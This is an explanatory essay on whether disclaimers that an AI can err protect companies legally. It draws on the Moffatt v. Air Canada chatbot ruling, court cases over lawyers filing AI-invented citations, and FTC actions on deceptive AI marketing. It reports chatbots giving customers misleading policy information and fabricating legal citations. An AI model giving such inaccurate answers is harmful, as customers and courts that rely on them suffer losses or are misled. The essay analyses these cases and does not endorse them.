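In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that said customers could not apply after traveling. Moffatt bought two tickets for about 1,640 Canadian dollars, applied within the week and got no refund, although an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

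The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot as part of its website and awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

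In such a claim, a fallibility notice could affect whether the company took reasonable care and whether the customer's reliance was reasonable. The tribunal sided with Moffatt on both questions. It found that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. But the decision does not mention any notice on the chatbot, so it is unclear what difference one would have made. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms, but failed because it had not submitted them. A company that had a clear notice and submitted its terms might do better, although it would still have to explain why it invited customers to ask a chatbot that they should not rely on.

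Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclaimers appear to give limited legal protection. Most of the later rulings they cite concern lawyers who filed invented citations. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), for example, an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to show why she should not be held in contempt. A disclaimer may even hurt a professional in court, because it makes it harder to claim ignorance of the risk.

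Warnings that an AI advisor can be wrong can also conflict with how the company markets it. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission began Operation AI Comply, a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. One target, DoNotPay, had to pay $193,000 after claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. Another had sold an AI security scanner that failed to detect handguns.

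A company that wants to sell its system as reliable has a reason to keep its warning vague. "Can make mistakes" hardly contradicts an advertisement, since it is true of any product. Listing the kinds of questions the system often gets wrong would help users more, but it would undercut the advertising and could be evidence that the company knew about the fault. A warning that the chatbot was unreliable on refunds would have helped Moffatt, but an airline that knew enough to write one would have had little excuse for not correcting the chatbot.
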